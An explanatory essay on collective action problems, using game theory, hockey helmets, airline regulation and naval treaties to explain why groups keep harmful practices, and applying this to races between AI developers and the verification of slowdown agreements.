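# Why harmful behaviour continues when everyone wants to stop: competition on several factors, costly negotiation and failed coordination

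## Why would people keep doing what all of them want to stop?

In a collective action problem, every member of a group would gain if all acted together in a certain way, but each member, deciding alone, has reason to act otherwise. Such problems can keep harmful practices going. Whalers deplete the whales they live on, and neighbouring states pay for weapons that none of them would need if the others disarmed. The members of such a group may sincerely want everyone to stop and still carry on. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have studied this pattern for decades, and writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) now use it to explain why developers and governments may find it hard to slow down together, though people disagree on whether all of them want to.

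A well-known example comes from ice hockey, before the professional league made helmets compulsory. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a *Newsweek* report on why players still went without helmets after a stick struck Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins in the head in 1969. The Chicago star Bobby Hull blamed vanity, many players thought a helmet would make them less effective, and others feared that opponents would laugh at them. One player called it foolish not to wear a helmet, but said he went without one "because the other guys don't". He added that nobody would mind if the league forced everyone to wear one. Don Awrey, shaken by Green's injury, vowed to start wearing a helmet whatever anybody said, but Schelling reports that he did not.

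One man's statement in a magazine is weak evidence of what most players felt. But a column in the Taipei Times (2005) reports that hockey players almost always vote for a helmet rule in secret ballots, even though they skate without helmets when they are free to choose.

### What "wanting to stop" means

A player who says he wants hockey without helmets to end may mean that he will wear one whatever the others do. A team of such players has no problem to solve, because each will put on a helmet. He may instead mean that he will wear one if enough others do. Or he may only want his opponents to wear helmets that weigh them down while he plays without one.

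The argument holds only if people are conditionally willing to stop, meaning that they want to stop if enough others do too. A secret ballot is a fair test of this, because conditionally willing people will vote for a rule that binds everyone, while those who only want others to stop have no reason to.

However, conditional willingness comes in degrees. One player may be glad to keep his helmet on once the others wear theirs. Another may prefer a league where everybody wears a helmet to one where nobody does, and vote for the rule, but still play without his own if he thinks he can get away with it. Both would agree to stop in order to get everyone else to stop, but they are in different strategic situations, and a remedy that works for one may fail for the other.

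### Three games with one set of numbers

Game theorists describe such situations by listing each actor's choices and assigning each outcome a number, the payoff, for how much it is worth to each actor. In an equilibrium, no actor can gain by changing only its own behaviour. A Pareto improvement makes at least one actor better off and nobody worse off. Schelling was interested in what he called an "inefficient equilibrium", where everybody does what is best for himself given what the others are doing, yet all would be better off if all did the opposite.

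The table gives the payoffs for two actors who can each stop or continue. The first number in each pair goes to actor 1 and the second to actor 2.

| Outcome | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Both stop | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| Actor 1 stops, actor 2 continues | 0, 4 | 0, 2 |
| Actor 1 continues, actor 2 stops | 4, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Both continue | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, each actor gets a higher payoff by continuing, whatever the other does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if the other stops, and 1 rather than 0 if the other continues. So both continue, and both get 1. If both stopped, each would get 3, which is a Pareto improvement. But this is not an equilibrium, because either actor could then raise its payoff to 4 by resuming the old behaviour.

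The stag hunt changes one payoff, so that an actor that continues alone gets 2 instead of 4. The name comes from Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a deer only if each stays at his post, while any of them may run off after a hare. Each actor now does best by doing what the other does, stopping if the other stops (3 against 2) and continuing if the other continues (1 against 0). There are two equilibria, and neither actor would gain by cheating on the better one, in which both stop. Which one they reach depends on what they expect of each other. If actor 1 puts the probability that actor 2 stops at *p*, stopping is worth 3*p* on average and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so stopping is the better bet only when *p* is above one half. In the philosopher Brian Skyrms's harsher version, a shared stag is worth 4, a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, and hunting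 stag alone is worth nothing. A hunter then has to be more than three-quarters sure of his partner for stag to be the better bet. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms 2001) describes rational players as pulled in opposite directions by considerations of mutual benefit and personal risk.

In a choice among agreements, both actors are ready to stop but have not settled how. Plan A gives actor 1 a payoff of 3 and actor 2 a payoff of 2, while plan B gives them 2 and 3. If they do not settle on the same plan, the old behaviour continues and each gets 1. Either plan is a Pareto improvement on no agreement, but neither is a Pareto improvement on the other. Both plans are also equilibria, so once both actors have joined one, neither has a reason to leave it. The danger is that, before they agree, each holds out for its favourite and both are left with 1. Game theorists also call this game the battle of the sexes,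 and some writers call it a Schelling problem.

The hockey players probably did not all face the same strategic problem. A player who feared ridicule was in something like a stag hunt, because ridicule fades once everyone wears a helmet. A player who believed that a helmet slowed him down was in a prisoner's dilemma, because he had reason to want to be the only one without a helmet. Schelling adds that a rule can itself change the payoffs. A player who chooses to wear a helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires.

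The games call for different remedies. Schelling divides improvements into those that last on their own once people reach them and those that need coercion or an enforceable contract. The online post *A taxonomy of coordination problems* makes a similar division. A prisoner's dilemma calls for some punishment of people who don't cooperate. In a stag hunt, the difficulty is getting enough people to move at the start, so the post recommends assurance contracts, under which people commit on condition that enough others do. Where people disagree over which agreement to make, they can negotiate a compromise, vote, or let a leader or an impartial judge decide.

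Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report on what can go wrong when many AI systems interact, use "miscoordination" for agents that share a clear objective and still fail to align their behaviour to achieve it. The agents must have identical preferences over outcomes, so the term covers teammates who win or lose together but not rivals for a prize only one can win. In one of their experiments, two language models had to make way for an emergency vehicle, and neither had anything to gain from blocking the road. One was trained to yield to the right, as in the United States, and the other to the left, as in India. The pair failed in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training.

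None of the three games above strictly meets this definition, because the actors in each rank some outcomes differently. Hammond and colleagues classify failures between agents with different goals, including races to the bottom, as "conflict". But they allow that miscoordination can occur where interests largely overlap, which would include many stag hunts. The everyday meaning is broader still and covers any case in which mismatched choices keep people from an outcome they all prefer.

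### The argument in steps

The claim that a group can go on with something all its members want to stop rests on four premises:

1. Every member is conditionally willing. It would rather that all stopped, itself included, than that all continued.
2. The members compete on several factors at once, such as price, speed, quality and safety, and a member that stops loses ground on at least one of them.
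3. To stop together the members must settle on a shared alternative, and negotiating one costs them time, information and advantage.
4. A member that stops while too few others follow ends up worse off than if it had carried on.
5. Therefore the group may continue the behaviour although every member would prefer that all stop.

Premises 1 and 4 are enough for an inefficient equilibrium. If stopping alone is a loss, nobody gains by stopping first, even though everybody would be better off if all stopped (premise 1). Premise 2 explains why stopping alone is so often a loss in practice, and premise 3 explains why the members do not just negotiate an agreement to stop. The conclusion uses "may" because a group can escape the equilibrium if its members can negotiate easily or trust each other enough.

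In a larger group, it is less likely that everyone wants to stop, since any one member may not. Unanimity is not always necessary, though. In one of Schelling's diagrams, members differ in how much they give up by holding back. The thirty per cent who give up the least would gain by holding back together, even if no one else did. The coalition could grow to ninety per cent, but the last tenth would have no interest in joining.

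Competition also becomes harder to leave as the number of competitors grows, because it takes only one rival to keep competing on a factor where the rest have agreed to ease off. In Schelling's whaling example, if newcomers cannot enter the trade, the temptation to keep hunting can grow as other whalers hold back, because more whales are left for the one who continues.

The work of negotiating grows quickly with the number of actors if each has to deal with every other. Two actors need one conversation, while ten need forty-five, and each newcomer may favour a different plan. Large groups avoid some of this by voting or appointing representatives, but they must first agree on how to vote or whom to appoint.

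Stopping becomes riskier as the number of actors grows. Skyrms quotes David Hume's remark that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow but a thousand persons cannot. Suppose, in the stag hunt, that a stop works only if everybody joins, that one holdout leaves those who stopped with 0, and that each of the others will stop with a probability of 0.9, independently of the rest. With six others, the chance that all of them stop is about 0.53, just above the one half that makes stopping worthwhile. With seven, it falls to about 0.48, so a cautious actor continues even though each of the others is as likely to stop as before.

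A larger population does not always make cooperation harder. The effect depends on how the smallest group that gains by acting together grows with the population. Schelling imagines a harbour that clogs when more than 40 vessels use it. If 90 of 100 shipowners agree to operate a third of the time, 30 of their vessels are out at once, the 10 free riders bring the total to 40, and the scheme is worthwhile. With 120 owners, all of them would have to take part. By contrast, a fixed number of owners can share the cost of a lighthouse and break even no matter how many others use its light for free. Schelling also shows that adding people can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a game with a good equilibrium, if a coalition can become large enough to make joining the best choice for everyone outside it. He notes that this does not work for every prisoner's dilemma.

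### Where the argument comes from

Hume gave the core of the answer in the eighteenth century, but the modern version begins with the economist Mancur Olson. In *The Logic of Collective Action*, Olson (1965) argued that rational, self-interested members of a large group will not act on their common interest unless someone coerces them or offers each a separate reward for contributing, "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good". Many social scientists had taken for granted that people with a common interest would act on it. Olson was writing about contributions to a shared benefit, such as union dues, but the same logic applies to restraint. When there are only two options, as Schelling observes, one can describe the same act as doing good or as refraining from harm.

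Olson made a partial exception for small groups, where he expected some voluntary effort, though usually too little. This is the most contested part of his theory. In *Paradox of Group Size*, Oliver and a co-author object that empirical studies point the other way, and that a larger group has more resources and more potential contributors. Their objection applies more to lighthouses, where a few committed members can pay for the whole benefit and a big group is more likely to contain them, than to harbours, where nearly everyone has to hold back.

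The best-known example of the problem is a pasture open to all, described by the ecologist Garrett Hardin in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). Each herder keeps the whole gain from an extra animal but bears only a share of the damage to the grass, so the herds grow until the pasture fails. Hardin proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", which is close to what the hockey player wanted from his league. Later researchers, most notably the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, found communities that had managed shared resources without collapse and without rules imposed from above.

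*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) brought these ideas to many readers outside the social sciences. Scott Alexander takes the name Moloch from a poem by Allen Ginsberg and uses it for a system that everyone helps sustain though nobody wants it. He imagines a country where every citizen must give himself electric shocks for eight hours a day, and where all must unite to kill anyone who breaks a rule, speaks against it or fails to enforce it. Every citizen hates this arrangement, but none can safely be the first to defy it. Alexander adds to Olson and Hardin an emphasis on competition, which is the source of Premise 2. When people compete for one thing, someone finds an advantage in sacrificing something else that people value. The rest must do the same or lose, and in the end their relative positions are much the same but all are worse off.

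Alexander puts different cases under one name. His factory owner would like to pay higher wages but fears that rivals would undercut him, which has the form of a prisoner's dilemma. His scientists would gladly adopt better statistics once everybody else did, which is a stag hunt. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch* makes a separate criticism, arguing that Alexander's essay seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that the outlook improves a good deal if they are assumed to be 95 per cent selfish instead.

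How much concern for others helps depends on the game. One way to model it is to add a fraction of the other actor's payoff to each actor's own. In the prisoner's dilemma above, stopping becomes the better choice once that fraction exceeds one third, so strong concern for others would end the problem, but a fraction of one twentieth would change nothing. In the stag hunt, an actor that expects the other to continue will stop only if it cares more about the other's payoff than its own. Even people who are very fond of each other can therefore continue, each waiting for a sign that the other is about to stop.

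## Would anyone cheat on an agreement to stop?

Suppose all the members of a group have agreed to stop, and each expects the others to keep their word. If a member would still gain by secretly resuming the old behaviour, the agreement needs verification (a way for outsiders to check that members comply) and a punishment that outweighs the gain from cheating. If no member would gain, the agreement holds without enforcement, and the difficulty is reaching it. A group that confuses these situations may spend years designing inspections it doesn't need, or trust an agreement that many of its members intend to break.

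Cheating brings an advantage in a prisoner's dilemma but not in a stag hunt or a choice among agreements. Which game people are playing depends on how they rank the outcomes, and outsiders often cannot see the ranking. CORE Econ's *Modelling the global climate change problem*, part of an economics textbook, describes two countries that can each restrict emissions or carry on as before. It shows that different rankings produce a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt or a third game, called hawk–dove. In hawk–dove, each country wants the other to restrict emissions, but the worst outcome for both is that neither does, so a country that is sure the other will carry on does better to restrict alone.

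### What repetition changes

An actor that cheats in a game played only once faces no later consequences. But most firms and governments deal with each other year after year, and each can base its behaviour next year on what the others do this year. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, each actor gets 3 if both stop and 1 if both continue, and if only one stops, it gets 0 while the cheat gets 4. Suppose two actors play this game repeatedly, see each other's choices, and both follow a rule that game theorists call grim trigger: each stops as long as neither has ever cheated, but once either cheats, both continue for ever.

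An actor's discount factor, written δ, is the weight it gives to a payoff one round away compared with the same payoff now. With δ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in the next round counts as 2.7 today. Keeping the agreement for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ).

A cheat gets 4 in the first round and then 1 in every later round, because the other actor never stops again:

4 + δ + δ² + … = 4 + δ / (1 − δ).

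Keeping the agreement is at least as good as cheating when 3 / (1 − δ) ≥ 4 + δ / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 4 − 3δ, or δ ≥ 1/3. Cheating gains 1 now but loses 2 in each later round, so only a very impatient actor would do it. The discount factor can also include doubt about whether there will be another round. An actor that values next year's payoff at nine-tenths of this year's, and thinks there is an even chance that the dealings will end before then, has a discount factor of 0.45, which is still above 1/3.

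Repetition has turned the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. The table shows the total payoff to the actor choosing the row when each actor either plays grim trigger or continues in every round, with δ equal to one half.

| | Other uses grim trigger | Other always continues |
|---|---|---|
| Use grim trigger | 6 | 1 |
| Always continue | 5 | 2 |

Each actor now does best by matching the other, so it should try to stop only if it thinks there is more than an even chance that the other will too. With δ = 0.9, the required chance falls to about 6 per cent, because the loss from a failed attempt lasts one round while the gain from a successful one lasts many. It never falls to zero, so two patient actors who are each certain that the other will continue still do best to continue.

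The result weakens if actors can hide what they do. If each breach is detected with probability *q*, the required discount factor rises from 1/3 to 1 / (1 + 2*q*). It is 0.5 when half of all breaches are detected and 0.83 when one in ten is.

Cooperation fails from the start if both actors know which round is the last. Nobody can punish a breach in the final round, so both continue then. Because they will continue in the last round whatever happens, neither loses anything by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Cooperation can also fail when cheating in one round might put an actor permanently ahead and beyond punishment. Suppose a cheat has a two in three chance of a permanent lead that gives it 4 in every later round, and otherwise suffers the usual punishment. Its expected payoff in each later round is 3, the same as if it had kept its word.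 It also gains 1 immediately, so it will cheat however patient it is. Some actors, such as a firm that expects to run out of money within the year, are impatient for ordinary reasons.

### Are most of these problems about agreeing?

In the online post *Most Prisoner's Dilemmas are Stag Hunts; Most Stag Hunts are Schelling Problems*, Abram Demski argues that most apparent prisoner's dilemmas are repeated, and so have a good equilibrium as well as a bad one. Reputation and enforceable contracts can also create a good equilibrium. But a repeated game usually has many good equilibria that favour different players, so the players have to choose among agreements. Demski gives the example of two friends who want to meet but prefer different pubs.

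In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Alice can declare that she will stop in only two rounds out of three, and that if Bob ever fails to stop, she will never stop again. With the payoffs above, she averages 3⅓ a round and Bob averages 2, which is twice what he gets if both always continue. If Bob is patient, he does better to accept than to fight. But he could make the same demand of her, and if neither gives in, both carry out their threats and get 1 in every round from then on. This is an example of the folk theorem, which holds that patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than they could secure alone. Demski concludes that most collective action problems are bargaining problems. He argues that once people have agreed on a solution, social norms or a government can usually carry it out.

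The word "most" is an empirical claim, and a reader later tested it on five examples from Wikipedia's article on the prisoner's dilemma. The reader judged that climate negotiations, personal relationships and the Cold War nuclear arms race fitted the pub game well. Advertising did not, because the law generally forbids rival companies to collude, so they cannot negotiate a truce. Doping in sport was harder to classify, because an athlete's own choice looked like a prisoner's dilemma with an authority that punishes cheats, while the negotiations over that authority's rules looked like the pub game. The reader considered giving doping half a point but gave it a full one, for a score of four out of five.

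This is one person's reading of a few cases, without any measurement of people's preferences. The doping case arguably counts against the claim, since without drug tests, athletes would gain by cheating. Demski wrote in the comments that the post badly needed a rewrite. Another reviewer argued that because people die, every game between humans has a limited number of rounds, so players reasoning backward from the last round should not cooperate. Vanessa Kosoy replied that cooperation can be an equilibrium when the number of rounds is finite but unknown, and that in a very long game, slightly imprecise players may cooperate even if they know when it ends. The reviewer accepted the correction.

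So Demski's argument is strongest where people deal with each other openly and for an indefinite time. Even there the two difficulties are connected because, as the political scientist James Fearon argued, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms when an agreement will last.

### Does racing ahead always pay?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, takes a much darker view, and applies it to AI. The working paper lists five conditions that together make a coordination failure persist:

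1. Several actors decide independently, and none can solve the problem alone.
2. Each can either hold back or seek an advantage, and seeking an advantage harms the others.
3. Seeking an advantage pays more than holding back, whatever the others do.
4. Everyone would be better off if all held back than if none did.
5. Structural barriers, such as the lack of a central authority or of reliable monitoring, prevent enforcement.

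According to Dasdan, AI development meets all five, and coordinating it is harder than controlling nuclear weapons was. The paper is preliminary, and Dasdan asks experts for criticism. Dasdan wrote it with the help of three AI systems but takes responsibility for its arguments.

The third condition separates this account from Demski's. Under Dasdan's own proof, restraint by everyone can be an equilibrium without it. The case for the condition is that an actor that accelerates while its rivals hold back may capture the whole market, and an actor that holds back while they accelerate becomes obsolete. But to establish the fourth condition, Dasdan argues that the winner of the race will probably deploy an unsafe system, so winning has a negative expected value. If that is also true for an actor that accelerates alone, it has no reason to accelerate, and the third condition fails.

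The two claims are compatible if an actor with no close rivals has time to be careful, so that winning is dangerous only after a close race. An actor's best choice then depends on how much holding back would reduce the risk when others race. If the others will cause a disaster anyway, joining them adds little risk and may still bring a prize. If one actor's restraint would make a disaster much less likely, that actor may do better to hold back alone, and the game is hawk–dove. Dasdan allows that actors may not weigh catastrophic risk in this way, in which case racing mainly wastes resources. That makes the temptation to race more plausible and the loss from racing smaller.

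The paper also applies the condition loosely to older cases. Dasdan lists bank runs as meeting it, but describes depositors who gain by withdrawing if others might withdraw. A depositor who expects everyone else to leave their money in the bank does not have this reason to withdraw, so a bank run is closer to a stag hunt.

Others reject the idea that racing is always in an actor's interest. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) calls this idea central to the case for racing to artificial general intelligence, and argues that racing is against an actor's own interest and makes opponents more likely to race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people chose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, and their unsafe choices depended partly on the opponent's behaviour and on fear of falling behind. That fits a conditional willingness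 to develop safely better than a fixed preference for unsafe development. But the danger in the experiment fell only on the person who took the risk, so the results cannot show how people would treat a catastrophe that affected everyone.

### Formal models of an AI race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model of trading safety for speed, in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so when μ is large, skill matters more than cutting corners. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 after a disaster and 1 − *e* if another team's AI works, where *e* measures the enmity between teams.

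Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, and all have agreed on full safety. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ, and it gains *e* from winning instead of a rival. But the lower safety also does harm in the one case in *n* where the team would have won anyway. Cheating therefore benefits a team only if *en* is greater than μ, in which case teams settle at a safety level of μ / (*en*). With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent for two teams and 80 per cent for five.

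Adding teams also raises the danger when every team knows every team's capability. When each knows only its own, the effect depends on μ. At an enmity of one half, the model's formulas give a risk of 56 per cent for two teams and 72 per cent for five if μ is 1. If μ is 5, the risk falls from 3 per cent for two teams to 1.3 per cent for five, because only the less capable teams cut corners, and such a team is less likely to win when there are more teams in the race. Armstrong and colleagues also found that the teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own.

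Each team in this model chooses once and cannot respond to the others. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two firms change speed at any time and see each other's progress. Safety research advances steadily at a speed *g*, slower than firms can develop AI, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading firm's capability passes what safety research can handle. A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. For firms that start level at the edge of safety, the outcome depends on how dangerous racing is:

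| Disaster rate from racing | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Both earn more by racing together than by keeping pace with safety, and they race |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Both racing and keeping pace are equilibria |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | Keeping pace is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not |

The middle row is close to a stag hunt. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a leading firm that slows down briefly while its rival keeps racing earns about 1.5 per cent less than it would by racing, so it races, although both firms would prefer to keep pace. In the bottom row, a leader gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does, which contradicts Dasdan's third condition. There is no level of danger at which both firms prefer to keep pace but cannot because a firm would gain by cheating. Each firm can see a breach and respond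 to it immediately, so a cheat never has time to gain undetected. The result does not cover firms whose capabilities are already far ahead of safety, since their losses from waiting may outweigh the benefits.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, concludes more pessimistically that a voluntary pledge to slow down would fail, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. In Gan's model, three labs each choose what share of their computing power to spend on making AI more capable. A catastrophe at any of them destroys what all of them stand to gain, but arriving early improves a lab's chance of winning a commercial prize. Under a common rule, a month's delay is worth accepting if it reduces the hazard by at least 0.25 per cent. A lab deciding for itself requires a reduction of 8.3 per cent, mostly because delay lowers its chance of winning the prize.

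In this scenario, labs that race get through the critical period in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe, while a common rule would lengthen that period to 69 months and cut the risk to 6 per cent. These figures depend on assumptions taken from a published scenario and are not forecasts. Gan used an AI system to derive and check the algebra and write the code, then checked the output.

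The models' predictions about cheating differ largely because their assumptions about time differ. In Gan's model, labs choose one research share for the whole period, so they cannot punish a rival that breaks its pledge. Real labs can change course, but they may learn of a breach only months later.

Gan's results support the earlier warning about the number of competitors. If adding labs does not change the total hazard at a given pace, the risk rises from 53 per cent with two labs to 75 per cent with three and 81 per cent with four. If each new lab brings its own hazard, labs may slow down as others join, but total risk still rises in every case calculated, up to five labs.

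### What inspectors would have to see

Delay in detecting a breach matters in the simple repeated game too. If a breach takes *k* rounds to come to light, cooperation requires δ*ᵏ* to be at least one third. Actors with a discount factor of 0.9 can tolerate a lag of ten rounds but not eleven. Fudenberg and Koh extend their model to AI systems that firms keep secret until release, and find that at intermediate levels of danger the agreement collapses if the lag exceeds a certain length. With a lag that long, the cheat has a lead it will not lose by the time its rival sees the breach. If racing is dangerous enough, the agreement survives any lag, because neither firm would want to cheat even in secret.

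Dasdan considers verification impossible because AI development takes place in software, people can copy trained models, and training runs can happen in secret. But large training runs need chips, data centres and electricity, which outsiders can in principle count. That count would give only a lab's total computing power, while the pace of development depends on how the lab divides it between serving customers, training stronger models and studying safety. In Gan's scenario, cutting the share of computing power used for research from 50 to 25 per cent delays the end of the critical period by only about four months, and a full year's delay requires a cut to 7.7 per cent. Inspectors could probably spot a lab that was racing at full speed. To enforce the year's delay, they would have to distinguish research from serving customers to within a few per cent of the lab's computing power.

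That probably requires inside access. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) that follows a lab's internal work to shorten or remove the lag. An evaluator can report only on labs that let it in, and it needs an agreed limit to check against. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits, but as Gan points out, it does not limit speed, so a lab could pass every audit while racing.

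Labs could also remove the reward for cheating by publishing their capability findings immediately. Gan shows that if every lab did this, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace a common rule would set. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

Openness may also be risky, if Armstrong and colleagues are right that teams take more chances when they know how close their rivals are. The teams in their model cannot respond to a breach, so they gain nothing from detecting one. An evaluator might keep most of the benefit of detection and avoid some of the risk by reporting only whether a lab has stayed within the agreed pace, not how capable its unreleased systems are.

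## How does competition on several factors keep the behaviour going?

An agreement on the pace of AI development would limit only one of the things developers compete on. They also compete for investors, customers, staff and computing power. In such multi-factor competition, the people who choose between rivals judge them on several factors at once. This can keep a harmful practice going in three ways. A firm that dislikes the harm may care more about other aims. Limiting one kind of competition may push rivals into another. And when several groups depend on each other's choices, none of them gains by changing until the others do.

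### Disliking a harm without putting it first

Nobody who runs a hospital wants patients to die of infected intravenous lines. Yet Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reports in his essay *Moloch's Toolbox* that infections of central lines (tubes into a large vein) used to kill 60,000 people a year in the United States. A five-item checklist, with steps as simple as washing one's hands, could prevent at least half of these infections, but American hospitals took many years to adopt such precautions even in part. Hospitals rarely published their results, and patients chose the nearest hospital that accepted their insurance, so reducing infections did not attract more patients.

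Yudkowsky classifies these as cases where the decision-makers would gain little from doing what helps somebody else. They may care about the harm, but they also care about revenue, survival, status or security, which rivals can take from them.

Suppose four firms use a harmful practice, and each would give up $10 million a year to see it end. A rule that binds all four would cost each firm only $4 million, because customers would have nowhere else to go, so every firm would vote for it. A firm that stops alone loses $12 million as customers leave, and removes at most a quarter of the harm, which is worth $2.5 million to it. Stopping alone would make sense only if the firm valued the end of the practice at more than $48 million. Knowing that firms want a harm to end therefore tells us little about what they will do, unless we also know how much they would give up to end it.

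### When a limit moves the rivalry elsewhere

If rivals agree to limit one form of competition, they may put the resources they save into another. Arbatskaya and Mialon (2008), in *Multi-activity contests*, model two players who compete for a prize through several activities at once, such as firms that seek a government contract by both becoming more efficient and lobbying.

Suppose two players compete for a prize worth 100 by spending on two activities. A player who spends *x* on the first and *y* on the second has an influence of *x*^0.6 × *y*^0.4, and its chance of winning is its share of the two players' combined influence. The activities are complements, because a player who spends nothing on one gets no benefit from the other.

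When the players have equal influence, a 1 per cent rise in one player's influence raises its chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point, which is worth 0.25. Spending 1 per cent more on the first activity raises influence by 0.6 per cent, which is worth 0.15. The extra spending costs 0.01*x*, so a player keeps adding to *x* until it reaches 15. By the same reasoning, *y* reaches 10. Each player spends 25 and wins half the time, for an average payoff of 25. If both had spent a tenth as much, their chances would have been the same.

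Now suppose that both players accept a cap of 5 on the first activity. A 1 per cent rise in *y* is still worth 0.10, so each player still spends 10 on the second activity, and none of the rivalry shifts there. Total spending falls from 25 to 15 each, and each player's payoff rises to 35.

However, each player would gain by breaking the cap. A player who ignores it while the other complies can get about 41, leaving the other with 21. If both ignore it, each gets 25 again. These payoffs make a prisoner's dilemma, and Arbatskaya and Mialon show that this happens more generally. Players who are similar enough in an activity would both be better off without it, but if its cost is low enough, each has a reason to break an agreement to restrict it.

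The result changes if one activity can replace the other. In *Additive Multi-Effort Contests*, Hausken (2016) objects that multiplying the activities' effects assumes a player needs some of every activity to have any chance, which is less realistic when there are more activities. An election campaign, for example, can succeed without negative advertising. His model adds the effects instead. If a unit of spending is equally effective on either activity, only the total matters, and each player spends 25 with or without the cap. In less extreme cases, the saving depends on how poorly the second activity substitutes for the first.

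| How the activities are related | Each player's spending without a cap | With a cap of 5 on the first activity |
|---|---|---|
| Complements, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 | 15 + 10 = 25 | 5 + 10 = 15 |
| Perfect substitutes | 25 in any mix | 5 + 20 = 25 |
| Substitutes, the second costing a quarter more for the same effect | 25 + 0 = 25 | 5 + 18.75 = 23.75 |
| Substitutes, the second costing twice as much for the same effect | 25 + 0 = 25 | 5 + 15 = 20 |

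A limit can even make matters worse. Hausken finds that an extra activity may save the players money if spending a little on it adds a lot of influence. Suppose spending *y* on the second activity adds 4√*y* to a player's influence, while each unit spent on the first adds one. Each player then spends 17 on the first activity and 4 on the second, or 21 in all. If they ban the second, each goes back to spending 25 on the first.

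Limits also have a different effect when the rivals are unequal. In the earlier case of complements, if the first activity costs the weaker player eight times as much as it costs the stronger one, the stronger player wins 78 per cent of the time. Because neither can change the likely result much, each spends only 6.9 on the second activity. If a cap holds both to one unit of the first activity, the contest becomes even and each spends 10 on the second. Capping an activity that had kept the weaker player in contention would instead widen the gap and reduce spending on the other activity.

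A cap that evens out the contest lowers the stronger player's payoff from about 60 to 39 and raises the weaker player's from 5 to 32, so the stronger player has good reason to refuse it.

### Airlines that could not compete on price

US airlines operated under a limit of this kind from 1938 to 1978, while the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between states, on which routes, and at what fares. The airlines had wanted this protection because they, like the politicians of the 1930s, feared that open competition would ruin the industry. *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how the board usually rejected discounts and let few airlines onto each route. In 1958, the 100 busiest routes included 57 that effectively had two airlines and another 23 that had only one.

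Two airlines were enough for the rivalry to continue. An airline that could not offer a cheaper seat could still offer a flight at a more convenient time, so airlines scheduled more flights than they could fill. Emptier planes raised the cost per passenger and reduced profits, so airlines asked for higher fares. In the early 1970s, the board adopted a fare formula that assumed planes were 55 per cent full and allowed a 12 per cent return, partly to stop airlines from raising fares to cover empty seats.

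Pacific Southwest Airways flew only within California, where the board had no power over it, and filled 72 per cent of its seats in the early 1960s. The big interstate airlines filled between 52 and 59 per cent of their coach seats from 1969 to 1974. These figures come from *Lower Airline Costs Per Passenger Are Possible In The United States*, a 1977 report by GAO, the US government's audit office. It estimated that fares in those years were 22 to 52 per cent higher than less regulated airlines would have charged, and that this cost passengers $1.4 billion to $1.8 billion a year.

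Extra flights explain only part of that gap. When GAO repeated the calculation using the actual share of seats filled, fares still came out 19 to 39 per cent too high. The interstate airlines also put fewer seats in each plane and used their planes for fewer hours. Still, the share of seats filled rose once deregulation removed the limit, as the argument predicts. It went from the low to mid 50s per cent to the low to mid 60s, according to a Cato Institute article.

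The limit prevented price wars, and eleven of the sixteen original national airlines were still flying in the late 1970s. Passengers got more frequent flights and more room, though GAO warned that they would have to give up some of this in return for lower fares. But airlines that had hoped to profit from an end to price competition spent much of the gain on competing in other ways, because price and flight frequency were close substitutes for them.

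### Cruisers after the Washington Naval Treaty

When a treaty limited their battleships after the First World War, navies turned to cruisers, a less effective substitute. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons and Japan 315,000, and the five powers agreed to build almost no new ones for ten years. The treaty limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster ship, to 10,000 tons and eight-inch guns, but it did not limit how many cruisers a navy could have.

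The navies soon began to build cruisers close to the maximum size. By the end of 1928, Japan had started 12 of these heavy cruisers, Britain and Australia 15 and the United States 8, totalling about 330,000 tons. Britain, the United States and Japan failed to agree on limits to the number of heavy cruisers at Geneva in 1927, but in London in 1930 they agreed on ceilings of 18 for the United States, 15 for the British Empire and 12 for Japan. The British and Japanese ceilings equalled the numbers those navies had already started.

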